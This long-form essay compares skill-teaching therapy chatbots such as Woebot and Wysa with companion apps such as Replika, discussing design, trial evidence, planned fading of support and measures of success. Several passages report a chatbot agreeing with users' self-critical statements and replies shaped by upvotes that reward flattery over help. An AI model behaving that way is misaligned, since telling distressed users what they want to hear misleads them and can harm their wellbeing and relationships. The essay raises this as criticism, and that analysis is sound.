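# Skill-teaching therapy bots and companion apps: two designs for emotional support

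## Two kinds of emotional support app

Emotional support apps are programs that people talk to, usually by typing on a phone, when they feel anxious, low or lonely. There are two main designs. A skill-teaching bot, such as Woebot or Wysa, leads users through short structured exercises that teach techniques for handling distress. A companion app, such as Replika, offers a continuing relationship with an artificial character. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction. It adds that companion chatbots are not explicitly mental health treatments, though many people confide in them and use them to cope with loneliness.

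Skill-teaching bots take most of their material from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts and to change what they do. A human CBT therapist spends some time on psychoeducation, teaching clients how a problem such as anxiety works and what helps. The therapist also sets homework between sessions, such as keeping a diary of worries or making a phone call the client has been avoiding. Many therapists also ask clients to track their mood, so that both can see which days went badly and what came before them. All of this can be broken into small, repeatable steps, which is probably one reason chatbot makers adopted CBT.

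### Woebot, Wysa and Replika

Alison Darcy, a clinical research psychologist, launched Woebot in 2017 with a team of psychologists and AI specialists at Stanford. Darcy told TIME that the app could reach people on a waiting list for care and give people the clinic's tools before things got really bad. Some clinicians also recommended it to clients as a way to do homework.

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes an early version of Woebot used by students. On the first day, the bot introduced itself as closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person. It began each conversation by asking what was going on in the student's world, then asked about their mood, which the student described with a word or an emoji. Next it offered a short video or word game, often about cognitive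 distortions, the habitual errors of thinking that CBT teaches people to spot. Once a week it sent a chart of the student's moods with a sentence or two of commentary.

About 1.5 million people used Woebot, which began on Facebook Messenger. Woebot Health, the company behind it, told people downloading the late version that they needed an access code from a care provider, employer or other partner. In April 2025, the company announced that it would retire the app on 30 June, and it did so (HLTH, 2025, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*). Darcy blamed the cost and challenge of meeting regulatory requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025).

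Wysa was made by a company called Touchkin, with the stated aim of building "mental resilience". *Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care* (Sinha, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), written by company employees, gives its launch year as 2016, while *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* gives 2017. Users don't need an account and don't give their name. *An Empathy-Driven, Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agent (Wysa) for Digital Mental Well-Being* (Inkster, Sarda and Subramanian, 2018) studied the 2017 version, in which new users told the chatbot about the latest major event in their life, filled in a depression questionnaire and answered a question about how they were coping. The app then offered exercises from CBT, mindfulness and several other approaches, depending on what the user wrote. The chatbot is free,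 but users pay for some tools and for live text sessions of 30 to 45 minutes with a human coach, who is a psychologist.

In 2026 Wysa reports over 6 million users, and most of its website is aimed at employers, insurers and health services, including NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England. It has also joined with two care companies, April Health and Kins. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* tested Wysa with London patients who were waiting for Talking Therapies treatment.

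Replika grew out of a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda built after her close friend Roman was hit by a car and died. Kuyda, a former journalist who was working on conversational software in San Francisco, tells the story in *Replika is building your next friend*, an interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI. She used their old text messages to make the chatbot write like him, and talking to it helped her grieve. Then strangers who had never met Roman got hold of the app and began confiding in it. Kuyda concluded that many people wanted someone who would listen at any hour and accept them as they were, and her company, Luka, released Replika in 2017.

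Replika users must be adults. A new user answers questions about friendship and their views on AI, then creates an avatar and, if they like, a backstory for it. Kuyda says some users want a friend, some want a mentor, and some fall in love.

In 2026 Luka replaced its Replika app with Replika 2.0, the product's first full rebuild. The company says the changes include lifelike 3D avatars, natural voice conversation, live video calls and a new memory system, and that Replika has more than 42 million users. Dmytro Klochko, chief executive since 2025, presents the rebuild as a way to help people flourish in real life, an idea he sets out in *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026).

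### Where the words come from

In a scripted chatbot, people write every line in advance and rules decide which line to send. Woebot worked as a decision tree. At most points the user picked a suggested answer, which determined the next branch; at some points the user could type freely, and software sorted the text to choose the branch. A retrieval-based chatbot compares the user's words with a store of prepared replies and returns the best match. Woebot Health's *Woebot, your behavioral health copilot* (2024), a booklet for health insurers, calls the bot "rule-based" and says its lines came from writers working with clinicians, while *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* classes it as retrieval-based. The distinction hardly matters to the user, because people write the replies in both designs.

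The drawback of skill-teaching bots is their rigidity. Fitzpatrick and colleagues asked users in Woebot's first trial what they liked least. The most common complaint, made by ten people, was that the bot misunderstood them or got confused by unexpected answers.

A generated reply comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to compose sentences word by word. It can respond to anything, including messages no writer foresaw, but nobody checks the reply before the user reads it. Replika admitted in a post on safety that if someone typed "I'm not good enough", the model might agree. The company explained that the model interpreted such statements literally and learned from users' upvotes, which tend to reward agreement.

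Companion apps add other features around the replies. Memory is the most important, because people expect a friend to remember past conversations. Replika describes its memory as layered. Users can read and delete some stored facts, while a deeper layer draws on patterns across the whole conversation history, so the character becomes more personal the longer someone uses it. An avatar gives the character a face, and users can earn or buy "gems" to spend on clothes, room settings and personality traits, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. The character also sends unprompted messages through the day. Some follow up on an earlier talk and others ask how the user is feeling, according to Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications*. Together these features make the character seem to go on existing when the app is closed.

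The two designs are ideal types, simplified for comparison, and no real product matches either exactly. Like a companion app, Woebot messaged its users unprompted every day or two, and told lonely ones that it was sorry to hear it. Woebot Health marketed it as a "digital companion" and also tested a generative version, as Campellone, Flom and colleagues report in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*. Replika has had a "Get Help" button that opens scripts the company designed with CBT therapists for panic, sleeplessness or negative thoughts. Its conversation was once mostly prewritten. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, the product evolved from "90% scripts & retrieval models". It still combines language models with scripted dialogue.

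### One message, two replies

The two exchanges below are invented, but the hour is realistic. Woebot Health found that three-quarters of its users used the bot outside ordinary working hours, with the longest sessions between 3 and 5 a.m. Kuyda says that Replika's users usually have one long session before going to sleep.

At 11:30 p.m., a user writes that their friend Maya has read their message without answering and is obviously sick of them.

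The skill-teaching bot first asks for a mood rating from 0 to 10, and the user gives a 3. It offers to work on the thought, and the user accepts. They write it down as a single sentence, "Maya is sick of me", and rate their belief in it at 80%. The bot then explains "mind reading", the CBT term for treating a guess about someone else's thoughts as a fact, and asks whether the label fits, and the user says it does.

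Next, the user weighs the evidence for the thought. Maya saw the message at six and has been online since. But she suggested a film only last week, and she once took two days to reply because she was working nights. The user rewrites the thought as "Maya hasn't answered and I don't know why", then rates their belief in the original thought again, now at 40%. That is still fairly high, but it may be about right, since the goal is an accurate thought and Maya could really be annoyed. The bot ends the ten-minute session by setting a task. The user will write down what they expect to happen, send Maya one ordinary message about the weekend in the morning, and later compare the prediction with the result.

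The core steps of this sequence (notice the thought, label it, rewrite it) appear in Woebot Health's booklet. There, people trying out the app practise as an invented character, Andre, who thinks "I'm going to get fired". The percentages come from the paper thought records that CBT therapists use.

The companion app instead replies that silence from a friend hurts, especially at night, and asks what has been going on with Maya. It brings up the birthday dinner that the user was nervous about two weeks ago. The user describes the dinner, then an older friendship that ended badly, and after a while they talk about music. The app doesn't ask for a rating or teach a lesson, and the conversation ends when the user, now somewhat calmer, gets tired. At noon the next day, the app sends a message asking whether Maya has written back.

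It may also suggest that the user write to Maya. Replika now advertises gentle nudges such as "message that friend again", so both conversations could end in the same text to the same friend. But on a later bad night when the phone is dead, a user who had the first conversation could try the procedure with pen and paper, if they remember it, though a single run-through is probably not enough for that. The second conversation gives the user an hour of company but no procedure to use later. Still, someone who is lonely at midnight may want company much more than a lesson, and the exercise can feel like filling in a form.

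### Capability and attachment

Capability is a user's ability to cope with distress, use skills and keep up human relationships without the app. It takes more than knowledge, since someone may be able to define mind reading and still never notice themselves doing it. Using a taught technique in daily life is called skill enactment. Attachment is an emotional tie to the app, shown, for example, by sadness at parting from it.

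How well users learn to cope and how attached they become to an app are better thought of as two separate scales than as opposite ends of one. A user can learn to handle worry and also grow fond of the bot that taught them. Another may work through the lessons, improve, and forget the app within a month. A third may look forward to every chat but cope no better than before, and a fourth may delete the app after two days, having learned nothing.

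Comments from people who used Woebot, a scripted chatbot, for two weeks in its first trial show signs of both attachment and capability. One student wrote, "I love Woebot so much. I hope we can be friends forever." Another participant described noticing "the types of thinking I was having and changing it" in everyday life.

*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger survey that points the same way. In it, 36,070 Woebot users answered a questionnaire on working alliance, which is the bond between a helper and the person helped, and their agreement on goals and tasks. On average, users scored the statement "Woebot and I respect each other" at 4.20 out of 5, but the statement that the sessions had made them clearer about how they might change at only 2.53. They had apparently formed a bond with the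 bot before learning much from it, though they had been using it for at most five days, which is too early to expect much learning. The sample also included only about a fifth of eligible users, and all of the researchers worked for Woebot Health. Feeling respected by a bot is also a much weaker sign of attachment than being sad to lose it.

People get attached to novels, dogs and their therapists, and attachment is not harmful in itself. The worry is dependence, which means continuing to want or need the app without a matching benefit, or in a way that crowds out other support. One reviewer on Replika's App Store page professed to love a companion called Gina "almost more than I love myself" less than a day after meeting her. That is strong attachment, but nobody could tell from a review written on the first day whether it is dependence.

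### How a trial measures a difference

People tend to download these apps when they feel bad, and many would feel better a few weeks later anyway. Testimonials and before-and-after scores cannot separate that recovery from the effect of the app, but a randomised trial can. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use the app or to join a control group, which gets something else or nothing, and afterwards compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should differ at the start only by chance, and those differences matter less as the groups get bigger.

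In Woebot's 2017 trial, a computer assigned 34 students to the bot and 36 to an online book about depression. After two weeks, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on a 27-point depression questionnaire and the book group 13.7. To compare such a gap with results on other questionnaires, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The result, called an effect size and written d or g, was 0.44 in this trial; about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate. Among students who finished the study, anxiety fell in both groups, so that drop can't be attributed specifically to Woebot.

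The depression result is encouraging but tentative. The trial was small, Woebot's founder co-wrote the paper, and 31% of the book group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. The book contained no CBT, so the benefit may have come from Woebot's exercises, with the conversation adding little. A lower depression score also does not show that the students became more capable. They might have felt better because they had learned to question their thoughts, or because they received cheerful messages every day. In the second case, the benefit could end when the messages did. Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not follow the students beyond those few weeks, so we cannot tell from their trial which explanation is correct.

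## The case for teaching skills and then stepping back

Alison Darcy wanted conversations with Woebot to be short. When Schweizer Monat asked her in *People are more willing to disclose to an AI* whether the app added to people's screen time, she said that a conversation typically took five to ten minutes and that the main aim was to reduce symptoms, so "once a user feels better, there's no need to continue the conversation". She contrasted this with the attention economy, where companies try to hold people for as long as possible. In *Woebot, the virtual therapist*, an interview on the podcast Should This Exist?, she said that Woebot itself would cut a conversation off, and that building a chatbot to keep somebody talking felt "a little weird" to her.

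Darcy called Woebot "DIY therapy" and compared it to a machine that fires tennis balls. A player uses the machine to improve their swing, then plays against people. On The TED AI Show's *AI therapy is here. What does it mean for you?* (2024), she said that the skills belong to the user, and that Woebot only guides them through using the skills so they can get back to their life. She also wondered why schools don't teach CBT techniques to everyone, before problems become serious enough for a clinic.

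Wysa's *FAQs* similarly say that the app helps people "build mental resilience skills and feel better". The company says ten hours of in-person therapy are rarely enough to break long-held patterns of thought, so people can use the bot to practise what a therapist has taught them. It also hopes that talking to the bot about something private will give users the confidence to tell a friend, a relative or a professional. MIT Solve's *AI Coach for Mental Resilience* describes a version of Wysa for survivors of modern slavery that teaches them to reframe thoughts and steady themselves, and helps them improve their relationships with other people.

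Darcy was explaining when a conversation should end, which isn't quite a promise to step back. A user who feels better tonight may still open the app tomorrow. The case for stepping back altogether goes further than she did, but it follows fairly naturally from how CBT is supposed to work.

### Why a skill should outlast the app

CBT therapists hold that habits of thought and action keep distress going, whatever set it off. For example, the user who decided that their friend Maya was sick of them might stop writing to her for fear of a snub. Maya may then write less herself, and the user would take her silence as proof and never learn that she was working nights again.

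People can change such habits, but an explanation is seldom enough. The user has to catch the thought while it still feels true, check it, and then do what they would have avoided. They have to repeat this until it takes little effort, which is why CBT therapists set homework. A bot is well suited to this kind of drill. Darcy says that human therapists tend to drift from a technique over time, whereas a scripted bot will go through the fortieth thought record as thoroughly as the first.

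A user who can carry out the technique alone can use it when their therapist is on holiday or the company behind the app has closed. So if the teaching worked, the benefit should last after the app is gone, and that is when to measure it.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that people who practice a skill in the app will also use it outside. Someone could complete forty thought records and learn mainly how to answer a bot's questions. CBT's starting claim also has limits, since someone behind on rent may stay anxious however accurately they think.

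### What would count as success

This reasoning gives a skill-teaching bot a fairly clear objective. Some months after users stop using it, they should cope better without help than if they had never used it. Time spent in the app is not part of the objective. A user who learns the technique in three weeks and deletes the app is a success, though most app companies would count them as a lost customer.

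Some evidence suggests that time spent in an app is a poor way for a company to judge how much its product helps. In *User Engagement Clusters of an 8-Week Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Hoffman, Flom and colleagues sorted 202 Woebot users by how they used and felt about the bot. Just under a third were "efficient engagers", who used the app least but felt most engaged with it. Their depression and stress fell more than those of typical users. But they had started out more resilient, and the study had no control group, so they might have improved more with any app or none.

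Researchers usually use a symptom score at the end of the programme, such as the total on a depression questionnaire, as a stand-in for the objective. Symptoms matter in their own right, but the score can be misleading. Someone who has become good at handling worry may still score worse in the month their mother dies. Random assignment roughly balances such bad luck between the two groups, but it can't balance the effect of the cheerful messages that may have helped students in Woebot's first trial, because only one group receives them. Darcy's own test of success, "do you feel better now or not?", is even more immediate than a symptom score.

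A trial could get closer to the objective by removing the app at week eight and following up at month six. The researchers would repeat the symptom questionnaire and give each person an upsetting situation and a blank sheet of paper to see whether they could work through it unprompted. They would also ask how often the person had done this in the past month. Hoffman and colleagues asked one similar question, about how far people had applied Woebot's suggestions in daily life. That measures skill enactment, but only by self-report and while the programme was still fresh in users' minds.

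### An eight-week fade

In teaching, scaffolding is temporary help that lets a learner do something they can't yet do alone. Planned fading means withdrawing that help step by step as the learner improves. A parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle does both, holding the saddle at first and later running alongside with a hand near it.

A bot might do the same with the thought exercise for the invented user from before. In the first three weeks, the bot supplies every step, as it did on the night Maya didn't answer, and also suggests how a fairer version of the thought might begin. The user does the exercise four or five times a week, about Maya, a curt email from their manager, and a party where nobody talked to them for ten minutes.

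From week four to week six, the bot only prompts. If the user writes that their manager wants "a quick chat" tomorrow and is going to sack them, the bot asks, "What would you do with that thought?" and waits. The user has to remember to rate the thought, look for the label and weigh the evidence. If they get stuck, the bot no longer suggests wording but gives one hint, perhaps that they have listed three reasons for the thought and none against.

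In the last two weeks, the bot only reviews the user's work. When the user's sister cancels a visit, the user works through the resulting thought in a notebook on the bus home. On Sunday they copy the entry into the app, and the bot points out that they didn't plan a way to test the thought. They decide to ring their sister and suggest another date. After week eight, the bot stops sending check-ins, and the user has the notebook and a one-page summary of the steps.

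The schedule is only a rough guide, and a user who needed twelve weeks would have that long. A sensible bot would move on when the user had completed, say, three exercises in a row without a hint, and would go back a stage if they began to struggle.

Fading also differs from talking less often. A user who went from seven conversations a week to one would be no more independent of the bot if it still did all the remembering in that one conversation.

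The review stage would be hard for a scripted bot, which can check that the user filled in each box but can't easily judge what they wrote. A language model could do that better, but the TED AI Show's host quoted Darcy as saying that her team couldn't stop a language model from "just butting in and telling someone how they should be thinking". Current models are probably better at holding back when told to, and they would need to be, because supplying the answer in week seven would undo the fade.

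### What Woebot and Wysa did in practice

Woebot's makers documented short sessions, but their published descriptions don't mention a fade of this kind. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that in the 2017 trial the decision tree kept the same structure throughout and did not adjust to what a student had typed. It could match an exercise to an anxious mood, but it could not reduce its help for a student who had become good at it.

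Later versions ran longer, with no sign of tapering off. Prochaska, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *A Therapeutic Relational Agent for Reducing Problematic Substance Use (Woebot)*, tested an eight-week programme with more than 50 lessons and exercises. They called the bot a "guided self-help coach", and it prompted users to check in daily. A trial with tinnitus patients, *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, encouraged people to use Woebot daily for eight weeks, mostly for five to ten minutes at a time.

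Woebot Health's *Woebot for Adults Instructions for Use* (2024), a guide for clinicians, comes closest to describing a gradual withdrawal of support. The company recommended at least one conversation a day for the first three days and at least one a week after that. The stated aim was for patients to get to know the app early and then apply what they were learning in everyday life. This schedule is sensible for a teaching tool, but weekly use was a minimum with no end date, patients could talk to the bot as often as they liked, and the company did not describe the bot reducing its help over time.

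The same guide shows that the company had planned for the end of the program. Patients got notice well in advance and a grace period of at least seven days (the company recommended fourteen) to finish their exercises and ask their clinician about further support. The bot then displayed a message acknowledging their hard work and saying goodbye, and the chat, journal and mood tracker stopped working. This happened when the patient's membership ended, which might have come through a health provider or a research study, regardless of whether the patient could now manage alone. Woebot Health warned that losing access might cause "temporary upset", which suggests that some patients might not have been ready to stop using it.

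Wysa's programme is looser. The CEBC, a Californian clearinghouse that catalogues programmes for children and families, lists daily sessions of 5 to 15 minutes over three months, with optional occasional support for a year or longer. It records no homework component, which is surprising for an app built on CBT, although Wysa does encourage users to set goals and take small steps towards them. The programme's listed aims include learning coping strategies and building "a strong therapeutic alliance with the AI therapist", but they do not include being able to manage without the app.

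In a 2026 study, Sinha and colleagues examined whether people who used Wysa's chatbot and other tools completed more sessions with its human coaches. That's a reasonable question for a company worried about people dropping out of care early. But someone who stopped because they no longer needed a coach would have looked the same in the data as someone who gave up. Wysa advertises itself as "Always on, always there".

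The founders said a good deal in support of stepping back, but their companies described building little that would help users do without the bots. Some users may have needed the bots less as the weeks went by, though the companies documented no plan for bringing this about.

### Three objections

The couples therapist Esther Perel, a guest on Should This Exist?, thought skill-teaching was the wrong response to isolation. She said sociable people can fit such an app into a life full of other people, but if someone is already isolated, "why am I going to give you self-help?" She thought isolated people need to reach other people. Darcy largely agreed. She said that for someone who feels very isolated, or whose relationships have broken down, what helps is the relationship with a human therapist, which Woebot can't provide.

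That is a large concession, particularly because Woebot Health listed loneliness among the problems its app could help with. Part of the objection can be answered. Some lonely people have friends but avoid them because they expect rejection, and a thought exercise that ends in a message to Maya may be just what they need. A widower whose friends have mostly died needs company, and rewriting his thoughts won't provide it.

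Even people with plenty of friends may want company more than technique on a given evening. Wysa's makers say they learned from users that people mostly don't want their problems fixed and would rather talk them through with someone who doesn't judge. Woebot dealt with this by first asking whether the user wanted help or just to be understood. That's a good question, but a bot designed mainly to teach has much less to offer someone who just wants to be understood.

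Perel also objected that self-help puts the burden on the sufferer. In her view, it belongs to a society that treats problems as private and tells people, "I'll help you deal with this on your own." She added that negative emotions are often the right ones for the circumstances. An employee who has been given two people's work may be exhausted because there is too much of it. If their employer offers a resilience app instead of hiring someone, the employee has one more thing to do.

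Darcy accepted that there is an individualistic self-help industry, but didn't think that made all self-help individualistic. She said that sometimes you need a wrench to fix a leaky faucet and sometimes you need a plumber, and the important thing is to know which. CBT also addresses the objection, because a properly done thought exercise tests whether a thought is true, and "I can't finish this work in forty hours" may turn out to be accurate. In that case, the next step is to talk to the manager or a union. A bot built to find distortions may find one even in an accurate thought. It could avoid this by treating "the thought is accurate" as a normal result and helping the user plan what to do about the problem.

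The third objection comes from Woebot Health's own publicity. In *Solome Tibebu Interviews Our Founder*, the company said that Woebot could be there for people "across the lifespan, not just in a crisis", learning from them over time. Darcy also told Schweizer Monat that she had set out to make something people would want to use every day. Both aims are hard to reconcile with teaching people skills so that they no longer need the bot.

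Stepping back is easier to reconcile with lifelong availability if people don't use the bot continuously. Darcy described some people who used Woebot intensively for a few weeks during a bad period and others who used it in moments of distress, like a painkiller. Depression and anxiety often come back, and someone who returns for a refresher after two good years hasn't failed to learn. One could check this by seeing whether people who return need less help the second time. Darcy also described people who chatted briefly every day as general maintenance. The case is weaker for them, because a daily habit might keep a skill fresh or substitute for one, and usage figures alone would look the same either way.

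### Withdrawing help without withdrawing access

In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) are mainly worried about what happens when a company or research team switches off a mental health chatbot that people have come to rely on. They argue that users may feel grief or anxiety, much as clients can feel abandoned when a therapist ends treatment badly.

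For planned endings, they propose "scaffold then fade", in which the AI gradually shifts responsibility to the user. The bot would explain this at the start, presenting it as a sign of progress, and let users adjust the pace. They also cite the American psychologists' ethics code, which requires therapists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it. A bot that followed this rule would track progress and work towards an ending when the user had met their goals, whereas Woebot's farewell came when a membership ran out.

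Announcing the end on the first day might put people off before they have learned anything. Kelly and colleagues take this risk seriously, but note that fewer people drop out of time-limited psychotherapy than out of the open-ended kind, perhaps because a deadline encourages them to get on with the work. Nobody knows whether the same is true of bots, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their framework still needs testing.

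They also cite the 2017 Woebot trial for the claim that abrupt discontinuation led to "a resurgence of depressive symptoms in some users", which would matter a great deal here if it were true. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported no such resurgence, and they had no follow-up data that could have shown one. Symptoms may well return when some people lose a bot, but this trial provides no evidence of that.

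Kelly and colleagues are interested in fading, but they think long-term access may be better than even the best-planned ending. They imagine a client who finishes therapy but keeps the AI, with the therapist notified if there are signs of relapse. Whether to keep access open is mostly a separate decision from whether to step back. A company can withdraw help within the exercises, so that the user does more of the work, and still leave the app on their phone in case they need it.

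A user who can always ask the bot may never find out whether they could manage without it. A break would be an easy way to find out. The bot could suggest a month without the app, with the notebook for bad nights and the option of coming back early, and then ask how it went.

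## The case for a companion that stays

A month without the app is a reasonable test for someone learning a skill, but it would be odd for a friend to suggest one. People don't stop seeing their friends once they can cope alone. Defenders of companion apps start from this difference, arguing that if a user needs company, an app designed to be given up takes away what was helping.

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, describes its purpose more broadly. In *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, Rödder asked her why people need Replika. Kuyda said they need someone who is always there, knows them and helps them make the right decisions, and called it "a therapist, friend and partner all in one". Those roles don't fit together easily, because a good therapist expects therapy to end and must not become the client's partner. Replika also tells new users that it doesn't replace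 therapy, and Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that it isn't a mental health app. So the case for a companion that stays has to rest on its roles as friend and partner.

### A need rather than a missing skill

Kuyda attributes loneliness more to not being understood than to a shortage of people. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eugenia Kuyda* episode in 2020, she said that people in long relationships can be lonely too, because they lack someone who sees and understands them. She grew up on the outskirts of Moscow, writing what she calls horrible poetry, and thinks of herself at 17 when she builds AI friends. That teenager may have been right that nobody understood her, so a lesson in spotting distorted thoughts would not obviously have helped.

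She also told the Lex Fridman Podcast how her team decided that its product would be a friend. For a few weeks, team members rated their daily conversations on a scale from one to ten, where one was a conversation they would pay to avoid and ten was one they would pay to have. Calls to the cable company and anything about scheduling scored lowest. A chat with a stranger in a coffee queue got a five or six, and talks with therapists and old friends scored near the top. In most of the conversations they valued, the team members could be vulnerable and did most of the talking. Kuyda concluded that a chatbot that listened might be easier to build than a witty one. One start-up team's ratings of its own conversations are weak evidence about loneliness in general, but they help explain why Replika has no curriculum.

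Kuyda thinks acceptance does more than comfort people. She borrows the term "unconditional positive regard" from psychotherapy, where it means accepting a client without conditions, and says that "when we see that someone accepts us so deeply, we start to accept ourselves", which she thinks leads to big changes. If she is right, a companion could make its users more capable without teaching them anything. That is a fairly bold factual claim, because it assumes that acceptance from a program works like acceptance from a person who could have withheld it.

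Kuyda tells people who blame companion apps for loneliness that "we were already there before". She is right that loneliness came first, so the apps didn't start the problem, but they could still make it worse. Kuyda half concedes this when she compares them to smartphones, which she thinks are probably bad for us in many ways but also good for us.

The argument is most persuasive for people who have nobody else. In 2020 Kuyda said that Replika's most active users mostly lived in small towns and didn't earn much, and that many users had very old Android phones. In the interview with Rödder she said most were over 30. She keeps children off the app partly because they meet other people at school every day, and meeting people gets harder later in life. Without a companion app, the widower whose friends have mostly died may spend the evening watching television, so it seems unfair to compare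 the app with a close friend he doesn't have.

Kuyda says people don't have to fool themselves to enjoy a companion app. Replika tells users that it is an AI, and she points out that people have deep relationships with dogs and cats without taking them for humans. This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows that not every such bond is a delusion. But a dog doesn't claim to understand its owner's feelings, as a companion app can. A dog also needs walking, which gets its owner out of the house and talking to other dog owners.

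If people need company, they still need it after eight weeks of having it. A person who had a good friend last year still wants one this year, so a user who opens the app every evening for ten years hasn't failed at anything. A companion app therefore has a different objective from a skill-teaching bot. It should make the user's life better for as long as they use it, and leave room for the other people in their life. Long use is consistent with that objective but doesn't prove the app has met it, because dependence can also last for ten years.

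### Designing a friend

A friend brings up old conversations without being asked. Kuyda told Pioneers of AI that this is hard for a program because an assistant waits for a question and then looks up the answer, whereas a companion has to choose which old fact to mention. The interviewer had opened by recalling that Kuyda's baby was about 13 months old, which pleased her. A question about a headache from half a year earlier would have been "really weird". Kuyda's solution is to search stored facts and feed the relevant ones to the language model, while a second program constantly looks for something good to raise now.

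Reviewers on Replika's App Store page say their companion forgets what they have just talked about or offers breakfast at four in the afternoon. Some of these reviews may predate the 2026 rebuild.

The character has changed too. Early Replikas were always cheerful and talked only about the user. Kuyda's team came to think that a deeper connection has to be mutual, so they scripted conversations in which the character admitted to struggling and asked for help. It also kept a diary that the user could read. Some users take this seriously. One App Store reviewer, whose companion had mentioned boredom and loneliness, asked the company to let it have a friend for the days when the reviewer was too busy to say hello.

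Kuyda wanted a visible avatar partly to get people out of their phones. Augmented reality shows the avatar standing in the room through the phone's camera view, so it could comment on its surroundings and perhaps meet the user's friends. On video calls, users can now show the companion what they are looking at.

Connecting the companion to other apps helps it nudge users. A program that has only what a user types to it can't detect that they haven't written to a friend for two months. Kuyda told Rödder that a version then in testing could connect to email, calendars, chats and even purchases, and that "no human being has access to all that data". She meant this as an advantage, but it is also a good reason to be careful, since most people wouldn't give even a friend that much access.

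A companion that stays has to remain recognisably the same. The pet comparison is weakest here, because nobody can replace a dog's personality overnight. Luka did something close to that in 2023, when safety updates changed the behaviour of many companions. Kuyda spoke by phone to hundreds of upset users. She compared the change to waking up and hearing that your husband is now five times smarter, when you want the regular one back. In response, the company added a version history so that people could return to the model they had bonded with.

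One reviewer tried to create a second companion, and the new character told them that the first had died. The reviewer felt guilty, thinking they had killed it, until they went back and found it "slightly different". Friendship may have no planned end, but the user of a companion app depends on a company to keep the friend running, and a company can shut its app down, as Woebot's did in 2025.

### From thumbs-up to flourishing

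The most detailed technical account of how Replika was trained to reply describes the system of about 2021. In the Russian-language slides *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), Replika engineer Denis Fedorenko explained how the company replaced OpenAI's GPT-3, which it had been paying to use, with its own model. The engineers took GPT-2, an older, freely available model, and trained it further on Twitter conversations. They judged each version by the share of its replies that users upvoted.

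Luka set out to increase that share. It had a record of GPT-3's past replies and users' votes on them, so it trained its own model on the replies that got a thumbs-up. For each user message, the system generated about ten candidate replies, depending on how busy the servers were. Fedorenko didn't explain how it chose which one to send. He ended by saying that the company could keep improving the model according to users' requests "and thereby make them happier".

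The word "thereby" needs more support, because users may upvote replies that leave them worse off. Suppose the invented user whose friend Maya hasn't answered could get one of two replies. In the first, Replika says that the user deserves friends who write back, and that it is always here. In the second, it points out that Maya once took two days to reply because she was working nights, and suggests asking her about the weekend. At 11:30 p.m. the user would probably upvote the first. A model trained on many thousands of such votes will learn to give more replies like it. By spring the user may have lost a friend, and the share of upvotes wouldn't show it.

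Luka acknowledged in Replika's post on safety that upvotes tend to reward agreement. The app also asked users during conversations whether they felt happy, neutral or sad. That is closer to measuring whether the app helped, and Kuyda said in 2020 that 80% of conversations made people feel better. But she pointed out that a bottle of vodka can make someone feel better too, and said the company also had to check on users over a week or two. She mentioned the UCLA loneliness scale, a standard questionnaire on how often people feel lonely or connected to others.

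The system has changed since then. Kuyda later told Pioneers of AI that Luka ran several models at once and guided them with a written "constitution" describing what makes a good conversation and a good relationship. She said the training data included many conversations that make people feel better. The company did not train on users' own conversations, she said, though their feedback still shaped its updates. Replika's fact sheet for Replika 2.0 lists the new features but doesn't explain how the system chooses a reply or what its training rewards, so we can't assume that upvotes still drive it.

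The stated goal, at least, is now far from upvotes. In her TED talk *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, Kuyda (2025) judges a companion by human happiness and flourishing instead of clicks and screen time. She defines flourishing as having purpose, close relationships, good mental and physical health and enough money. It differs from feeling happy, since someone in mourning can have all of these and still be very unhappy. She wants to turn it into a "human flourishing metric" for the AI to pursue. Klochko has since made flourishing the single goal of the rebuild, and promised an AI that knows the people in a user's life and nudges the user to contact them.

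To know whether it had met that goal, Luka would have to ask users about their friendships, health, sense of purpose and finances when they joined, and again six months or a year later. It would have to include people who had stopped using the app, because those it had served badly would be more likely to leave. It would also need a control group. The company already runs A/B tests, which are randomised trials of different versions of the app, so it could give all its new users the same companion but only half of them the nudges, then see which half was doing better. That would test only the nudges, and to test the companion itself, Luka would need some volunteers to go without one for a while.

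Counting messages to friends would be easier, but it could mislead. Kuyda says a good companion shouldn't simply maximise social contact and should sometimes tell a user to drop a friend who is bad for them. That advice is risky from a program that has heard only one side. On the night in question, it would have heard only that Maya was ignoring the user.

Klochko's manifesto, the fact sheet and the App Store page contain no measure of flourishing. The company's public numbers are mostly about how many people use the app. For evidence of its effects, the company directs readers to Replika's *Press & Research* page and to independent studies. Such studies can be valuable, but they are no substitute for a company tracking its own users against its own goal. The company did once plan a relationship score, the "Relationship Bond", announced in the safety post, which would have rewarded users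 for treating their Replikas kindly.

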